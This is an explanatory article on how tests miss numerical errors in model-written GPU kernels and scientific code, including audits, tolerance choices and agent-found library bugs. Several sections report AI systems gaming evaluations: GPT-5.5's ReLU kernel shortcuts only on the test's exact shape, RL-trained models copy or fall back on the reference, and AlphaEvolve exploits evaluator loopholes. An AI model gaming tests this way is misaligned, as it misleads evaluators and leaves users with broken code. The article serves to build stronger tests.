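KernelBench's standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models had exploited this. One problem asks for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input untouched if it had exactly the shape used in the test, which gives the correct result when no number is negative. For other shapes, it ran a proper ReLU kernel. The measured speedup was 374×. KernelBench's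 prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs, so the model had seen both their shape and their range of values.

KernelBench-Verified adds hidden tests. It runs each kernel on the original inputs, on the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on the inputs with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposes the ReLU shortcut. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Of these 35, 26 were single operations, where a shortcut is easiest to find.

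The hidden tests also caught a kernel with what looks like a classic numerical error. GPT-5.5 had to normalise groups of numbers, which requires their variance. It used

variance = mean of the squares − square of the mean.

Computing variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is algebraically correct and needs only one pass through the data, which makes it attractive for fast code, but it is a well-known source of cancellation. For example, fp32 numbers close to 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a variance of 0.01, but both terms of the formula are close to a million, where fp32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. The computed variance can therefore be 0, 0.0625 or even negative, but not 0.01. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are about 0.33 and 0.25, and the subtraction loses only about two bits.

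The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, 0.236 when they were tripled and 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01. Zhang and colleagues attribute both failures mainly to the variance formula, but the kernel may have had another fault as well. Tripling every number in the formula multiplies both terms by nine and leaves the relative loss of precision unchanged. The kernel applies a nonlinear function and adds a bias before computing the variance, so scaling the inputs can change the ratio of mean to spread somewhat. But for cancellation alone to cause an error of 0.236 in fp32, the mean would have to be roughly a thousand times the spread.

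Some wrong kernels passed all four versions. One computed the hinge loss, an average over a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions, but matched the targets to rows instead of columns. The predictions and targets are random, so the correct and incorrect averages are almost the same. On the standard inputs, they typically differ by about 0.00001, which would pass even at a tolerance of 0.0001. Checking the individual terms before averaging would have shown that about half were wrong.

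Zhang and colleagues found the hinge-loss kernel by asking two language models to review 453 kernels that had passed every test and run faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review judged four of these to be wrong. Four is probably an undercount, because one of the models flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebra that happens to stay within the tolerance.

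One of the four is debatable, however. It computes cumulative products, in which each entry is the product of all the numbers so far, and stops once the product underflows to 0. For finite inputs this shortcut is exact, since every later product is also 0. The test is weak because in rows of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1, the product reaches 0 within about 150 steps, so more than 99% of the correct output is zeros. The tripled inputs would have avoided this, but the reference program did not return finite numbers on them, so Zhang and colleagues dropped that version of the test.

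### Shapes that never trigger the error

The hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified keep the original shapes, because programmers legitimately tune kernels for particular sizes. A kernel that should work for any size needs tests with several, as an error from Sarkar's study shows. A GPU usually processes a row in blocks whose length is a power of two, so a row of three scores needs a fourth, dummy score. In a softmax kernel the dummy should be −∞, whose exponential is 0. If the programmer uses 0 instead, the dummy takes a share of the probability:

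| Scores | Correct probability of the largest | With a dummy score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| −3, −2, −1 | 0.665 | 0.237 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0.665 | 0.665 |

A row of 256 scores fills its block exactly and needs no dummy, so a test at that length can't detect the error.

Sarkar assembled 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and nine with planted errors of a kind language models are known to make. Sarkar ran each kernel about 60 times on random inputs of varying shape, in fp32 and fp16, and compared the results with an fp64 reference. This procedure caught all nine faulty kernels and cleared all 15 correct ones. After one more correct kernel and one more faulty one were added, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

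Sarkar planted the errors, so the study doesn't measure how often models make them. Most are formula mistakes, such as a missing square root, rather than rounding errors. Sarkar reports that an ordinary one-shape test misses all nine errors, which is hard to accept. One error leaves out the factor ½ in GELU, which doubles every output. At x = 1 the kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, far outside any tolerance discussed here. Another gives leaky ReLU a slope of 0.1 for negative numbers instead of 0.01. KernelBench's inputs would hide that error because they are positive, not because of their shape.

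A follow-up supports this doubt. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs, and all seven caught formula slips like the missing ½ every time. Each method ran ten faulty kernels and 16 correct ones eight times each. The main results were:

| Choice of inputs | Faulty runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Row lengths 128, 256 and 512 | 51 of 80 | 0 of 128 |
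| Mixed row lengths | 57 of 80 | 0 of 128 |
| Row lengths 1, 3 and 7 | 62 of 80 | 0 of 128 |
| 5% of values replaced with NaN, infinity or 0 | 75 of 80 | 93 of 128 |
| Extreme values | 79 of 80 | 120 of 128 |

The difference between ordinary and awkward lengths came largely from two softmax kernels with padding errors. Ordinary lengths (128, 256 and 512) never exposed the errors, while awkward lengths (1, 3 and 7) exposed one in all eight runs and the other in five. But awkward lengths did worse than mixed lengths on a faulty attention kernel, catching it in two runs out of eight rather than four. With only eight runs per kernel, these differences are rough estimates.

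Extreme values flagged nearly every correct kernel, even though they appear to be the best detector of faulty ones. These inputs included NaN and infinity, and a correct kernel that receives a NaN should usually return one. Sarkar's checking program counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference had returned the same NaN. Many of the faulty kernels probably failed for the same irrelevant reason, so the 79 catches will be hard to interpret until someone repeats the experiment with that rule fixed.

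### Choosing a tolerance

If a test's tolerance is too loose, wrong kernels pass, and if it is too tight, correct kernels fail. To set tolerances in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) ran a correct kernel on many inputs for each operation and number format and recorded the largest error in each run. Sarkar then set each tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors.

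Most of the new tolerances were far tighter than the hand-picked ones. For attention in fp16, the absolute tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. Of 2,467 runs of faulty kernels, the hand-picked tolerances caught 1,805 (73.2%) and the new ones caught 2,034 (82.4%). False alarms rose from 0 to 20 among 1,882 runs of correct kernels.

That seems a good trade, but false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because Sarkar set the tolerances and counted the false alarms on the same runs, all from one type of GPU. Some of the tolerances are also smaller than one rounding step. Softmax in fp16 has the same tolerance as attention, 0.000023, but fp16 numbers just above 0.5 are 0.00049 apart, so a probability of that size passes only if it matches the reference to the last bit. A correct kernel that added its terms in a different order could easily fail. A relative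 term in the tolerance would prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues use a limit of 0.001 for fp32 because they consider KernelBench's 0.0001 too strict for long sums. Tightening the limit to 0.0001 lowered GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations from 99% to 83% and Kimi K2.6's from 96% to 72%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 83%. They think the rejected kernels mostly just added numbers in a different order, but the success rates alone can't show how many of those kernels were sound. They also estimate the rounding error from a unit roundoff of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, twice the true value for fp32. With the correct value, the typical relative error of a sum of a million terms is about 0.00006, within the stricter limit, though several such sums in a row could still exceed it.

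### When a search or training process depends on the test

The consequences are worse when a program generates many candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose that one kernel in 100 has an error that the test misses and that makes the kernel look faster than any correct one. A single attempt has a 1% chance of containing such an error, but the fastest of five attempts has a 5% chance, and the fastest of 100 has a 63% chance. Selection alone raises the risk, even though the error rate per attempt stays the same.

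Selecting code for speed is particularly likely to favour numerical errors, since numerical safeguards usually add running time. The one-pass variance formula saves a pass through the data, and so does a softmax that skips finding the largest score first. If the test inputs are too mild to make the unstable version fail, it gets selected because it is faster.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, feeds the test result back into the model itself. Baronio and colleagues trained a model called Kevin on 180 KernelBench problems in this way. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and one that passed the test scored

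0.3 + (PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time).

In the simplest version of the training, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. The training reinforces each attempt according to its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose 15 attempts are correct kernels that run as fast as PyTorch and score 1.3 each, and the sixteenth is a wrong kernel like the nearly empty softmax one, with a score of 283.3. The average is 18.9 and the standard deviation is 68.3, so the wrong kernel gets +3.9 and each correct kernel gets −0.26. The training therefore makes correct kernels less likely.

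The same thing can happen without an absurd speedup. If the other 15 attempts fail and score 0, the sixteenth gets +3.9 regardless of its speed. Baronio and colleagues saw this with weaker models. Those models rarely wrote a correct kernel, so the attempts that tricked the benchmark were probably the only ones with a positive score.

Baronio and colleagues report that models copied the PyTorch reference, inherited from it, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch. None of these tricks was numerical. In response, they gave a score of 0 to any program that contained certain words, such as "try" or "torch.nn". These rules would not stop a kernel that returned values below the tolerance, because it needs none of those words. After training, the share of test problems with at least one accepted kernel rose from 56% to 82%. Since the test again compared outputs on random inputs,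 some of the accepted kernels may be wrong.

Numerical exploitation did occur with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an evaluator scores each version. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. In one of them, the task was to find a function f that makes

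(smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Sooner or later, AlphaEvolve always arrived at a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

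For example, a program that estimates an integral from the values at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on will return 0 for sin²(100πx), because the function is 0 at every one of those points. The true integral from 0 to 1 is 0.5, and the whole difference is discretisation error. If a score divides by an estimate like this, an irregular function can raise the score without limit. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed steps, whose integrals a program can compute without sampling error.

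Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluators. One cause was checking a condition at only a finite set of points when it should hold everywhere. A function that must never be negative can then dip below zero between those points. Floating-point rounding can create similar loopholes. For a problem about the last sign change of a function, they compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions.

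### Accident or exploitation

The half-column sum and the unstable variance formula look like accidents. A programmer in a hurry could have made either mistake, and neither kernel contains anything specific to the test. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, by contrast, takes a shortcut when the input has the exact shape used in the test, and it contains a correct version for every other shape. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate. That word may or may not suit a language model, but the shortcut makes sense only as a way to get a good score.

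The softmax kernels are harder to classify. Agarwal and colleagues call them exploits, but note that they arose in ordinary sampling, without any optimisation against the test. A row of 393,216 scores is too long for a GPU to handle in one block, and 1,024 is a common block size. A model that left out the step that combines the blocks would produce this kind of kernel, so an accident seems more likely. If someone had used the benchmark's score as a training reward, as Agarwal and colleagues warn, the same accident would have earned a high reward and become more common.

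AlphaEvolve's irregular functions show that a system can exploit a weakness in its evaluator without the model understanding that weakness. Some rewrites will happen to raise the score by increasing the numerical error, and the system keeps them and builds on them.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More varied inputs, shapes and magnitudes will expose many accidents, but they help less against a search that receives the test results and can adapt to them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden test it had failed could adjust its output to that test without fixing the error. For the four kernels that they had judged wrong in a manual review, they removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated new kernels. On a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues had their evaluator check values at a limited number of points during the search, then rechecked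 the finished results on a finer grid not used for scoring.

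## How often accepted model-written code is numerically wrong

A wrong kernel that passes its test shows that the test misses some errors, but not how many accepted programs contain them. Researchers can estimate that by retesting accepted code more strictly. Dirigo's 8.6% is one such estimate, but it doesn't cover overflow, low-precision totals or lost NaNs.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) tested 2,638 accepted kernels for numerical faults, and 62.1% failed at least one test. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines kernels that return wrong numbers with kernels that differ from the reference only on unusual inputs.

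### Which kernels the audit covered

The kernels come from a public dataset of 8,920 examples for fine-tuning models to write GPU code. Each example ends in a Triton kernel that replaces a PyTorch module. Triton is a Python-based language for GPU programming. Shah and Shrestha selected 3,134 kernels for operations such as matrix products, softmax, normalisation and sums.

The dataset doesn't record whether a kernel passed its original test, so the study counted kernels with a recorded speedup as accepted. This left 2,970 kernels, from which the study then dropped 51 that took no floating-point input and 281 that failed for reasons such as compiler errors.

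A recorded speedup is imperfect evidence that a kernel was accepted. When Shah and Shrestha ran KernelBench's standard test with both tolerances set to 0.01, 166 of the 2,638 kernels failed. Some of these may have passed originally on other hardware or with other random inputs.

The kernels are also training examples rather than the output of a frontier model, so their failure rates don't describe what the best models of late 2026 write. The failure rates still matter because a model fine-tuned on faulty kernels will probably reproduce some of the faults.

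### The tests and their failure rates

The audit has twelve tests, which Shah and Shrestha call gates. Two had nothing to check in this dataset, and a third only checks that the output is on the right device. The other nine are below. Each rate is a share of the kernels the test applied to.

| A correct kernel should… | Kernels that failed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| return NaN and infinity exactly where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
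| give correct values on varied inputs, including 0, 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
| work for other input shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| keep an fp32 running total when the inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| stay within a rounding bound when the order of a sum changes | 351 | 13.7% |
| be accurate in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| treat numbers below the normal range as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
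| be accurate on an input designed to expose a bad summation order | 136 | 5.3% |
| return identical bytes in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

In the first test, the verifier places NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input. An ordinary comparison can cause a kernel to replace a NaN with a number. If a kernel implements ReLU as "if x is greater than 0, return x; otherwise return 0", the comparison is false when x is NaN, so the kernel returns 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. A loop that finds a maximum by replacing the current value whenever it reaches a larger one skips NaNs for the same reason.

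The running-total test checks for the kind of fault that makes a sum of ones stop growing at 2,048 when the total is kept in fp16. Shah and Shrestha set the test's error threshold at 2%. In their calibration, an fp16 total was off by 3.5% at 2,048 terms, so the test can detect an fp16 running total only in sums of about that length or longer.

The tests on varied inputs can expose overflow. One kernel for RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by their root mean square, returned NaN for inputs of 10⁶. Their squares, 10¹², are well within the range of fp32, so the kernel probably converted something to fp16, in which 10⁶ becomes infinity, and then divided infinity by infinity. KernelBench's standard test had accepted the kernel even at the stricter fp32 tolerance of 0.0001.

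### Failures that no tolerance can excuse

Any test with a tolerance invites the objection that the tolerance is too tight. Shah and Shrestha therefore also counted the kernels with faults that involve no tolerance at all, and found 1,043, or 39.5%. They describe these as "broken in a way no tolerance argument can excuse". The count combines five faults:

| Fault | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Losing or misplacing a NaN or infinity | 868 |
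| Different output from run to run | 126 |
| Failing to run at all | 62 |
| Returning the same block of memory for successive outputs | 25 |
| Causing a GPU error during the tests | 16 |

Without the first row, the total is 229 kernels, or 8.7%. This equals the sum of the other four rows, so none of these kernels has more than one of those faults. More than half of the 229 fail only because their output varies between runs.

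A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so varying output isn't always an error. A scientist who needs exact reproducibility would reject such a kernel, but others could use it safely. The remaining faults are serious but are mostly crashes and memory errors. The 39.5% therefore doesn't directly measure how often accepted kernels return wrong numbers on ordinary inputs.

Finite inputs would never trigger most of these failures. A NaN in the input usually means that something has already gone wrong, and losing it can hide that problem. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) points out that NVIDIA GPUs have no mechanism for flagging floating-point exceptions, so a NaN or infinity that survives to the output may be the only sign of one. *FlowFPX* (2024), which describes tools for tracing such values, warns that a NaN that disappears before the output can invalidate results without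 the user noticing.

While Shah and Shrestha were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, one parameter drifted until the model's internal state grew without limit, and a NaN appeared near step 250. Their kernels passed the NaN on, which let them find the cause and fix it. A kernel that turned the NaN into 0 might have let training continue with meaningless numbers.

Infinities can also be legitimate inputs. For example, −∞ fills unused positions in a softmax row, so a kernel that mishandles infinities can be wrong in normal use. Shah and Shrestha don't report how many of the 868 kernels failed only on NaNs.

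### Whether the audit was too strict

The standard test and the audit disagreed on 1,501 kernels, nearly always in the same direction:

| | Audit found no fault | Audit found a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test accepted | 985 | 1,487 |
| Standard test rejected | 14 | 152 |

A test that is merely stricter than another rejects everything the looser one rejects and some more, so all the disagreement is on one side. Shah and Shrestha mistakenly argue that it would disagree in both directions, and conclude that the split of 1,487 to 14 must reveal a blind spot in the standard test. The split is compatible with a blind spot, but also with an audit that is too strict.

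Even with its fp32 tolerance tightened to 0.0001, the standard test accepted 1,263 kernels that failed the audit. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from what the test checks rather than its tolerance, as expected when the most common fault is a lost NaN.

Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be broken, 8 to have real errors that matter only at some tolerances, and 7 to be out of scope. They later excluded only one of the 31 from the audit, so at least 6 of the out-of-scope kernels apparently still count towards the 62.1%. They chose the 31 to cover every type of fault, so the proportions don't necessarily hold for all 1,487. But the sample suggests that the 62.1% includes a substantial number of kernels that a careful reader would not call wrong.

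The researchers also ran the audit on seven kernels they had written themselves, and all seven passed. They had used six of these to set the tolerances, so only the seventh provides independent evidence on the tests that use tolerances. The result shows that careful programmers can write kernels that pass, but it doesn't show that programmers usually do.

### Results from other collections

Shah and Shrestha repeated the audit on 213 kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's own GPU language. The kernels came from the AI CUDA Engineer archive, which Sakana AI released in 2025 and which marks all of them as correct. All 213 failed a precision test because they are designed to handle only fp32. Excluding the precision tests, 43 kernels (20.2%) failed. The most common fault was breaking on a new input shape (37 cases). Only one kernel gave wrong values on varied inputs at the original shape.

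*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited 716 records from seven collections, including a sample from the same archive, and compared the results with those of six existing tests. In the two main collections of model-written kernels, the audit found wrong outputs in 4% to 10% of the kernels that an existing test had accepted. Overall, 56% to 71% of these accepted kernels failed the audit, mostly because they called a library routine for the main calculation. The audit's rules prohibited this, but the original prompts did not.

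To decide whether an output was wrong, Li and colleagues ran the reference program in both fp32 and fp64 and measured how much each entry differed. They set the tolerance for a kernel at about four times the 99th percentile of these differences, with a minimum relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵. They left the comparison undecided if the reference returned a NaN or an infinity, so their audit doesn't count the most common fault in Shah and Shrestha's results.

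The share of wrong kernels varied with the tolerance of the existing test:

| Existing test | Tolerance for fp32 | Accepted kernels with wrong output | Sound kernels rejected, all seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 10.1% | 11 of 172 |
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 9.1% | 9 of 172 |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 8.7% | 14 of 172 |
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 8.4% | 15 of 172 |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 4.1% | 17 of 172 |
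| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 4.0% | 21 of 172 |

Tests with a tolerance of 0.01 accepted about twice as many wrong kernels as tests with a tolerance of 0.0001 or 0.00001. Tightening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00001 caught no more wrong kernels and rejected more sound ones. Catching the remaining errors probably requires different inputs rather than a tighter tolerance. In another collection, for instance, a kernel for the function exp_sqrt was accurate on its first call, but three quarters of its entries were outside the tolerance on the second and third, so a test that called it only once would have passed it.

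These rates exclude 106 of the 470 kernels in the two main collections, which Li and colleagues could not judge. Human reviewers examined 19 undecided cases from the whole audit and found 8 defective, although they also counted forbidden library calls as defects. The true rate of wrong outputs could therefore be higher than 4% to 10%.

The two audits also report different error rates for the AI CUDA Engineer archive. Li and colleagues found wrong outputs in 35 of 229 kernels, while Shah and Shrestha found them in one in 213. The 35 include kernels that existing tests had already rejected, whereas Shah and Shrestha took only kernels that the archive marked as correct, and only from its simplest problems. The two teams also used different hardware and software versions, and the software version can affect the results. When Shah and Shrestha reran a sample of their main dataset on an older version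 of PyTorch, the share with a fault was 68.6% instead of 62.1%.

The best-supported estimate is that roughly 4% to 10% of accepted GPU kernels return a wrong result on fairly ordinary inputs. Dirigo's 8.6% falls within this range, even though Dirigo used a completely different method. Shah and Shrestha's 23.6% for varied inputs is much higher, probably in part because those inputs included extreme values such as 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶. All these figures count every mistake that changes the output, including wrong loop limits and missing terms, not just rounding errors.

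### Human-written code

A failure rate for model-written code is of little use for judging the models without the rate for human code on the same tests. The closest comparison is in Li and colleagues' audit, which included 89 Triton kernels from production software, presumably written mostly by people. Among kernels that the existing tests accepted, 4 of 40 in one group (10%) and 10 of 49 in the other (20%) gave wrong outputs. The range for the main model-written collections was lower, at 4% to 10%.

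These results are weak evidence that models write better kernels, because the numbers are small, the tasks differ, and Li and colleagues had to write the reference programs for the production kernels themselves. A mistake in a reference can make a sound kernel appear wrong. The audit found wrong outputs in 16 of the 26 records checked against references from the original repository, and in 14 of the 89 checked against references that Li and colleagues wrote. It also covered eight kernels from a curated handwritten set. The existing tests accepted seven, and none of those gave wrong outputs.

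*An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) examined 906 bug reports about established GPU software and identified 397 numerical bugs. Of these, 97 were precision bugs, split roughly equally among overflow or underflow, rounding, and conversion between formats. Another 239 concerned unsupported data types or operations, and about 48 involved NaN or infinity. The symptom was a wrong result in 179 cases and an error message in 181.

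The 906 reports came from a search for words such as "nan" and "overflow", so 397 out of 906 is not the share of all GPU bugs that are numerical. It also isn't a rate per program. People are less likely to report a wrong result than an error message, because they may never notice that the result is wrong.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues also built a tool that varies the inputs of mathematical functions to look for numerical faults. It reported 226 bugs across 186 functions in four GPU libraries, and developers had confirmed 60 of the bugs. Even widely used libraries can fail a test that searches for awkward inputs, which is one reason Shah and Shrestha's audit should have a human baseline. In one of the team's examples, a sum came out as 799.969 on a CPU and 794.618 on a GPU. KernelBench's test would accept this 0.7% difference at a standard tolerance of 0.01.

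### Rates in other kinds of code

The largest count of faults in model-written code comes from a study led from the University of Coimbra. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written them as solutions to programming-contest problems in four languages. Two categories, overflow and division by zero, have to do with arithmetic. With the basic prompt, the counts were:

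| Language | Runtime errors | Numeric overflow | Division by zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 1,616 | 62 (3.8%) | 75 (4.6%) |
| Java | 4,051 | 220 (5.4%) | 95 (2.3%) |
| C | 2,955 | 145 (4.9%) | 92 (3.1%) |
| Rust | 5,700 | 2,508 (44.0%) | 41 (0.7%) |

The high overflow figure for Rust comes mainly from the language. Rust can check whole-number arithmetic as a program runs and stop the program when a result is too large, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. Nogueira and colleagues infer that many overflows in the other three languages remain hidden. They are probably right, but the Rust figure can't be used to estimate how many, because Rust programs use unsigned numbers for list positions. Calculating 0 − 1 with these numbers overflows in Rust, whereas a C++ program using ordinary signed integers would get −1.

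Nearly all of these errors must come from integer arithmetic, since floating-point overflow and division by zero don't normally crash a program. The study has no category for lost precision and excludes programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, so despite its size it provides almost no evidence about floating-point errors.

Most of the models were also small or old. Overflow accounted for 74 of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 772 Java runtime errors, but none of the 132 from gpt-oss-120b, the newest model in the study. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced overflow's share of Java runtime errors from 5.4% to 2.6%.

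In an older security study, *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), overflow in addition, multiplication and subtraction made up a similar share of the violations found in C programs by CodeLlama-13B, about 5.3%. Both figures are percentages of faults, not of programs.

Scientific programs that run and return a wrong number are closer to the subject. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, had five models write quantum-computing programs for problems in physics, chemistry and optimisation. They compared each result with that of a conventional solver, and gave the model up to ten attempts. Combining their five problem families gives the following totals:

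| Model | Failed attempts | Share that ran but gave a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,983 | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,794 | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3,019 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,562 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2,592 | 42% |

Most of DeepSeek's failures were answers without usable code, so its low share of wrong numbers doesn't show numerical skill. GPT-5.2 had the fewest failures, but more than a third of them were wrong numbers. When it calculated the energy of a hydrogen molecule, it failed only 43 times, and in about 39 of those cases the program ran normally. Baresi and colleagues conclude that failures shift from crashes to numerical inaccuracy as models improve. The trend isn't perfectly regular, but it makes sense, because a model that rarely makes programming mistakes has mostly the harder, less visible errors left.

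A wrong number in this study can come from a wrong physical model, a crude approximation or an optimiser that stopped too early. Baresi and colleagues did not separate these causes from rounding error. They could tell that a number was wrong only because they limited the problems to sizes that a conventional solver could handle.

### Rates that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how often current frontier models introduce cancellation, overflow or an unstable formula into ordinary fp64 research code. The audits cover GPU kernels, mostly in fp32, and the studies of other code either exclude wrong outputs or don't trace them to a cause. scicode-lint's results for published research code show what share of its alarms were correct, but not what share of programs contain an error.

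There is also no proper human baseline, which would require people and models to write code for the same tasks and have it put through the same tests. No one has measured how often a numerical error in accepted code changes a study's conclusion. The existing audits count faults but don't check whether they affect published results.

Measuring how often accepted model-written code is numerically wrong would take a lot of work. If the true rate were 2%, measuring it to within one percentage point would take about 750 programs, each with a high-precision reference and inputs from the range the scientist cares about.

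## Numerical bugs that models found in established software

Human-written code also contains numerical bugs, even in libraries that much scientific software depends on. Language models have started to find some of them by searching for inputs on which a function doesn't behave as documented. Before that, users mostly found such bugs by accident.

### What users reported

Di Franco, Guo and Rubio-González (2017), in *A Comprehensive Study of Real-World Numerical Bug Characteristics*, examined 828 bug reports and proposed code changes from five libraries: NumPy, SciPy, LAPACK, the GNU Scientific Library (GSL) and Elemental. They identified 269 numerical bugs and sorted them into four categories:

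| Category | What goes wrong | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The code has a mathematical mistake, such as a formula copied wrongly | 99 | 37% |
| Special values | The code mishandles NaN, infinity, overflow or underflow | 76 | 28% |
| Convergence | An iteration or series diverges or takes too long to settle | 56 | 21% |
| Accuracy | Rounding spoils the result | 38 | 14% |

The 269 bugs make up 32% of the reports, but that share overstates how common numerical bugs are, because the researchers selected the NumPy and SciPy reports by searching for words such as "overflow" and "cancellation".

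The bugs gave a wrong result in 77% of cases, crashed the program in 13% and made it slow in 10%. Users seemed to come across the failing inputs "almost by chance". Some noticed a wrong result because they had repeated the calculation in a slower but more rigorous package, such as PARI/GP, which can work with as many digits as the user asks for. Di Franco and colleagues found no sign that users or developers had run any existing tools for detecting numerical bugs.

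One user averaged a million fp32 copies of the number 132.00005, and NumPy returned 133.966, which is larger than every number in the list. A plain fp32 running total explains this figure. Once the total passes 67,108,864, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 8 apart. Each later item is slightly more than 16.5 of these gaps, so rounding raises the total by 17 gaps, or 136, instead of 132. This happens about 491,600 times, which makes the mean almost 2 too high. Some developers argued that a more precise total would be too slow, and they closed the report without changing the code.

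Another user computed the maximum of −1, NaN and −2 in NumPy and got −2. Comparisons with NaN are false, so the function replaced −1 with NaN and then replaced NaN with −2. The developers changed the function to return NaN in such cases.

Di Franco and colleagues judged that simple pattern matching could have detected 4% of these bugs and program analysis another 29%. Detecting the remaining two thirds required knowledge of the particular mathematics, as did 80% of the fixes they examined. This is one reason to try language models, which were trained on text about most of the functions in these libraries.

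### An agent that proposes its own tests

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that a function's output must always obey, and a program searches for inputs that break it. Thinking of good rules is the hard part. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this. The agent is built on Claude Code and uses Claude Opus 4.1 and Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based tests.

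The agent first reads a module's source code and documentation and looks at how other code calls it. It then proposes rules the module should follow, such as that decoding an encoded value returns the original, or that a fast version of a function agrees with a simple one. It writes the rules as Hypothesis tests and runs them. If a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure is reproducible, whether the input is realistic and whether the code is meant to follow the rule. If a test passes, the agent checks that the test wasn't trivial. In one run, it noticed that its test had been catching and ignoring all errors. After it removed that part, the test exposed a bug.

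Some of the agent's instructions probably make it less likely to find numerical bugs. It is allowed to test only rules that the code claims to obey, which reduces false alarms, but most functions don't document how many digits of their results are correct. It is also told to dismiss extreme inputs that violate a function's unstated assumptions, but rounding errors are often large only for extreme inputs. The sample code in the prompt recommends leaving out NaN and infinity and keeping numbers between −10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰.

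Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, including NumPy, SciPy and pandas. It wrote 984 bug reports at a cost of $5,474. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs, and 16 of those to be worth reporting to the maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed at first and settled their differences by discussion. The sample left out the fifth of reports that Opus had scored lowest, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably below 56%.

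Opus then rescored every report with a stricter rubric. Of the 21 with full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. A model's ranking of its own reports can therefore save reviewers a lot of time, although 21 is a small sample.

Maaz and colleagues did not count how many of the 984 reports were numerical. They picked five particularly interesting reports to send to maintainers, and one of these, about NumPy, described a numerical bug. One of the other four turned out not to be a bug. The agent had reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers explained that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar.

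### Negative samples from a positive distribution

The numerical bug was in numpy.random.wald, which draws random numbers from the Wald (inverse Gaussian) distribution. This distribution describes, for example, how long a randomly moving particle with a steady drift takes to cover a given distance, so its values are always positive. The function takes two positive parameters, the mean μ and the scale λ.

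The agent tested that no sample was negative. It used Hypothesis to generate means from 10⁸ to 10¹⁵ and scales from 0.1 to 10, and drew 1,000 samples for each pair. The test failed, for example, with a mean of 10⁸ and a scale of about 1.1.

The standard sampling method, which NumPy used, draws a number Z from the normal distribution, sets y = μZ², and computes

x = μ + (μ / 2λ) · (y − √(y² + 4λy)).

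The sampler returns x with probability μ / (μ + x) and μ²/x otherwise. When the mean μ is much larger than the scale, almost every sample is x.

The formula for x cancels twice. Take μ = 10⁸, λ = 1 and Z = 2, so that y = 4 × 10⁸:

| Step | Exact value | fp64 |
|---|---|---|
| y² + 4λy | 160,000,001,600,000,000 | the same |
| Square root | 400,000,001.999999995 | 400,000,002 |
| y minus the root | −1.999999995 | −2 |
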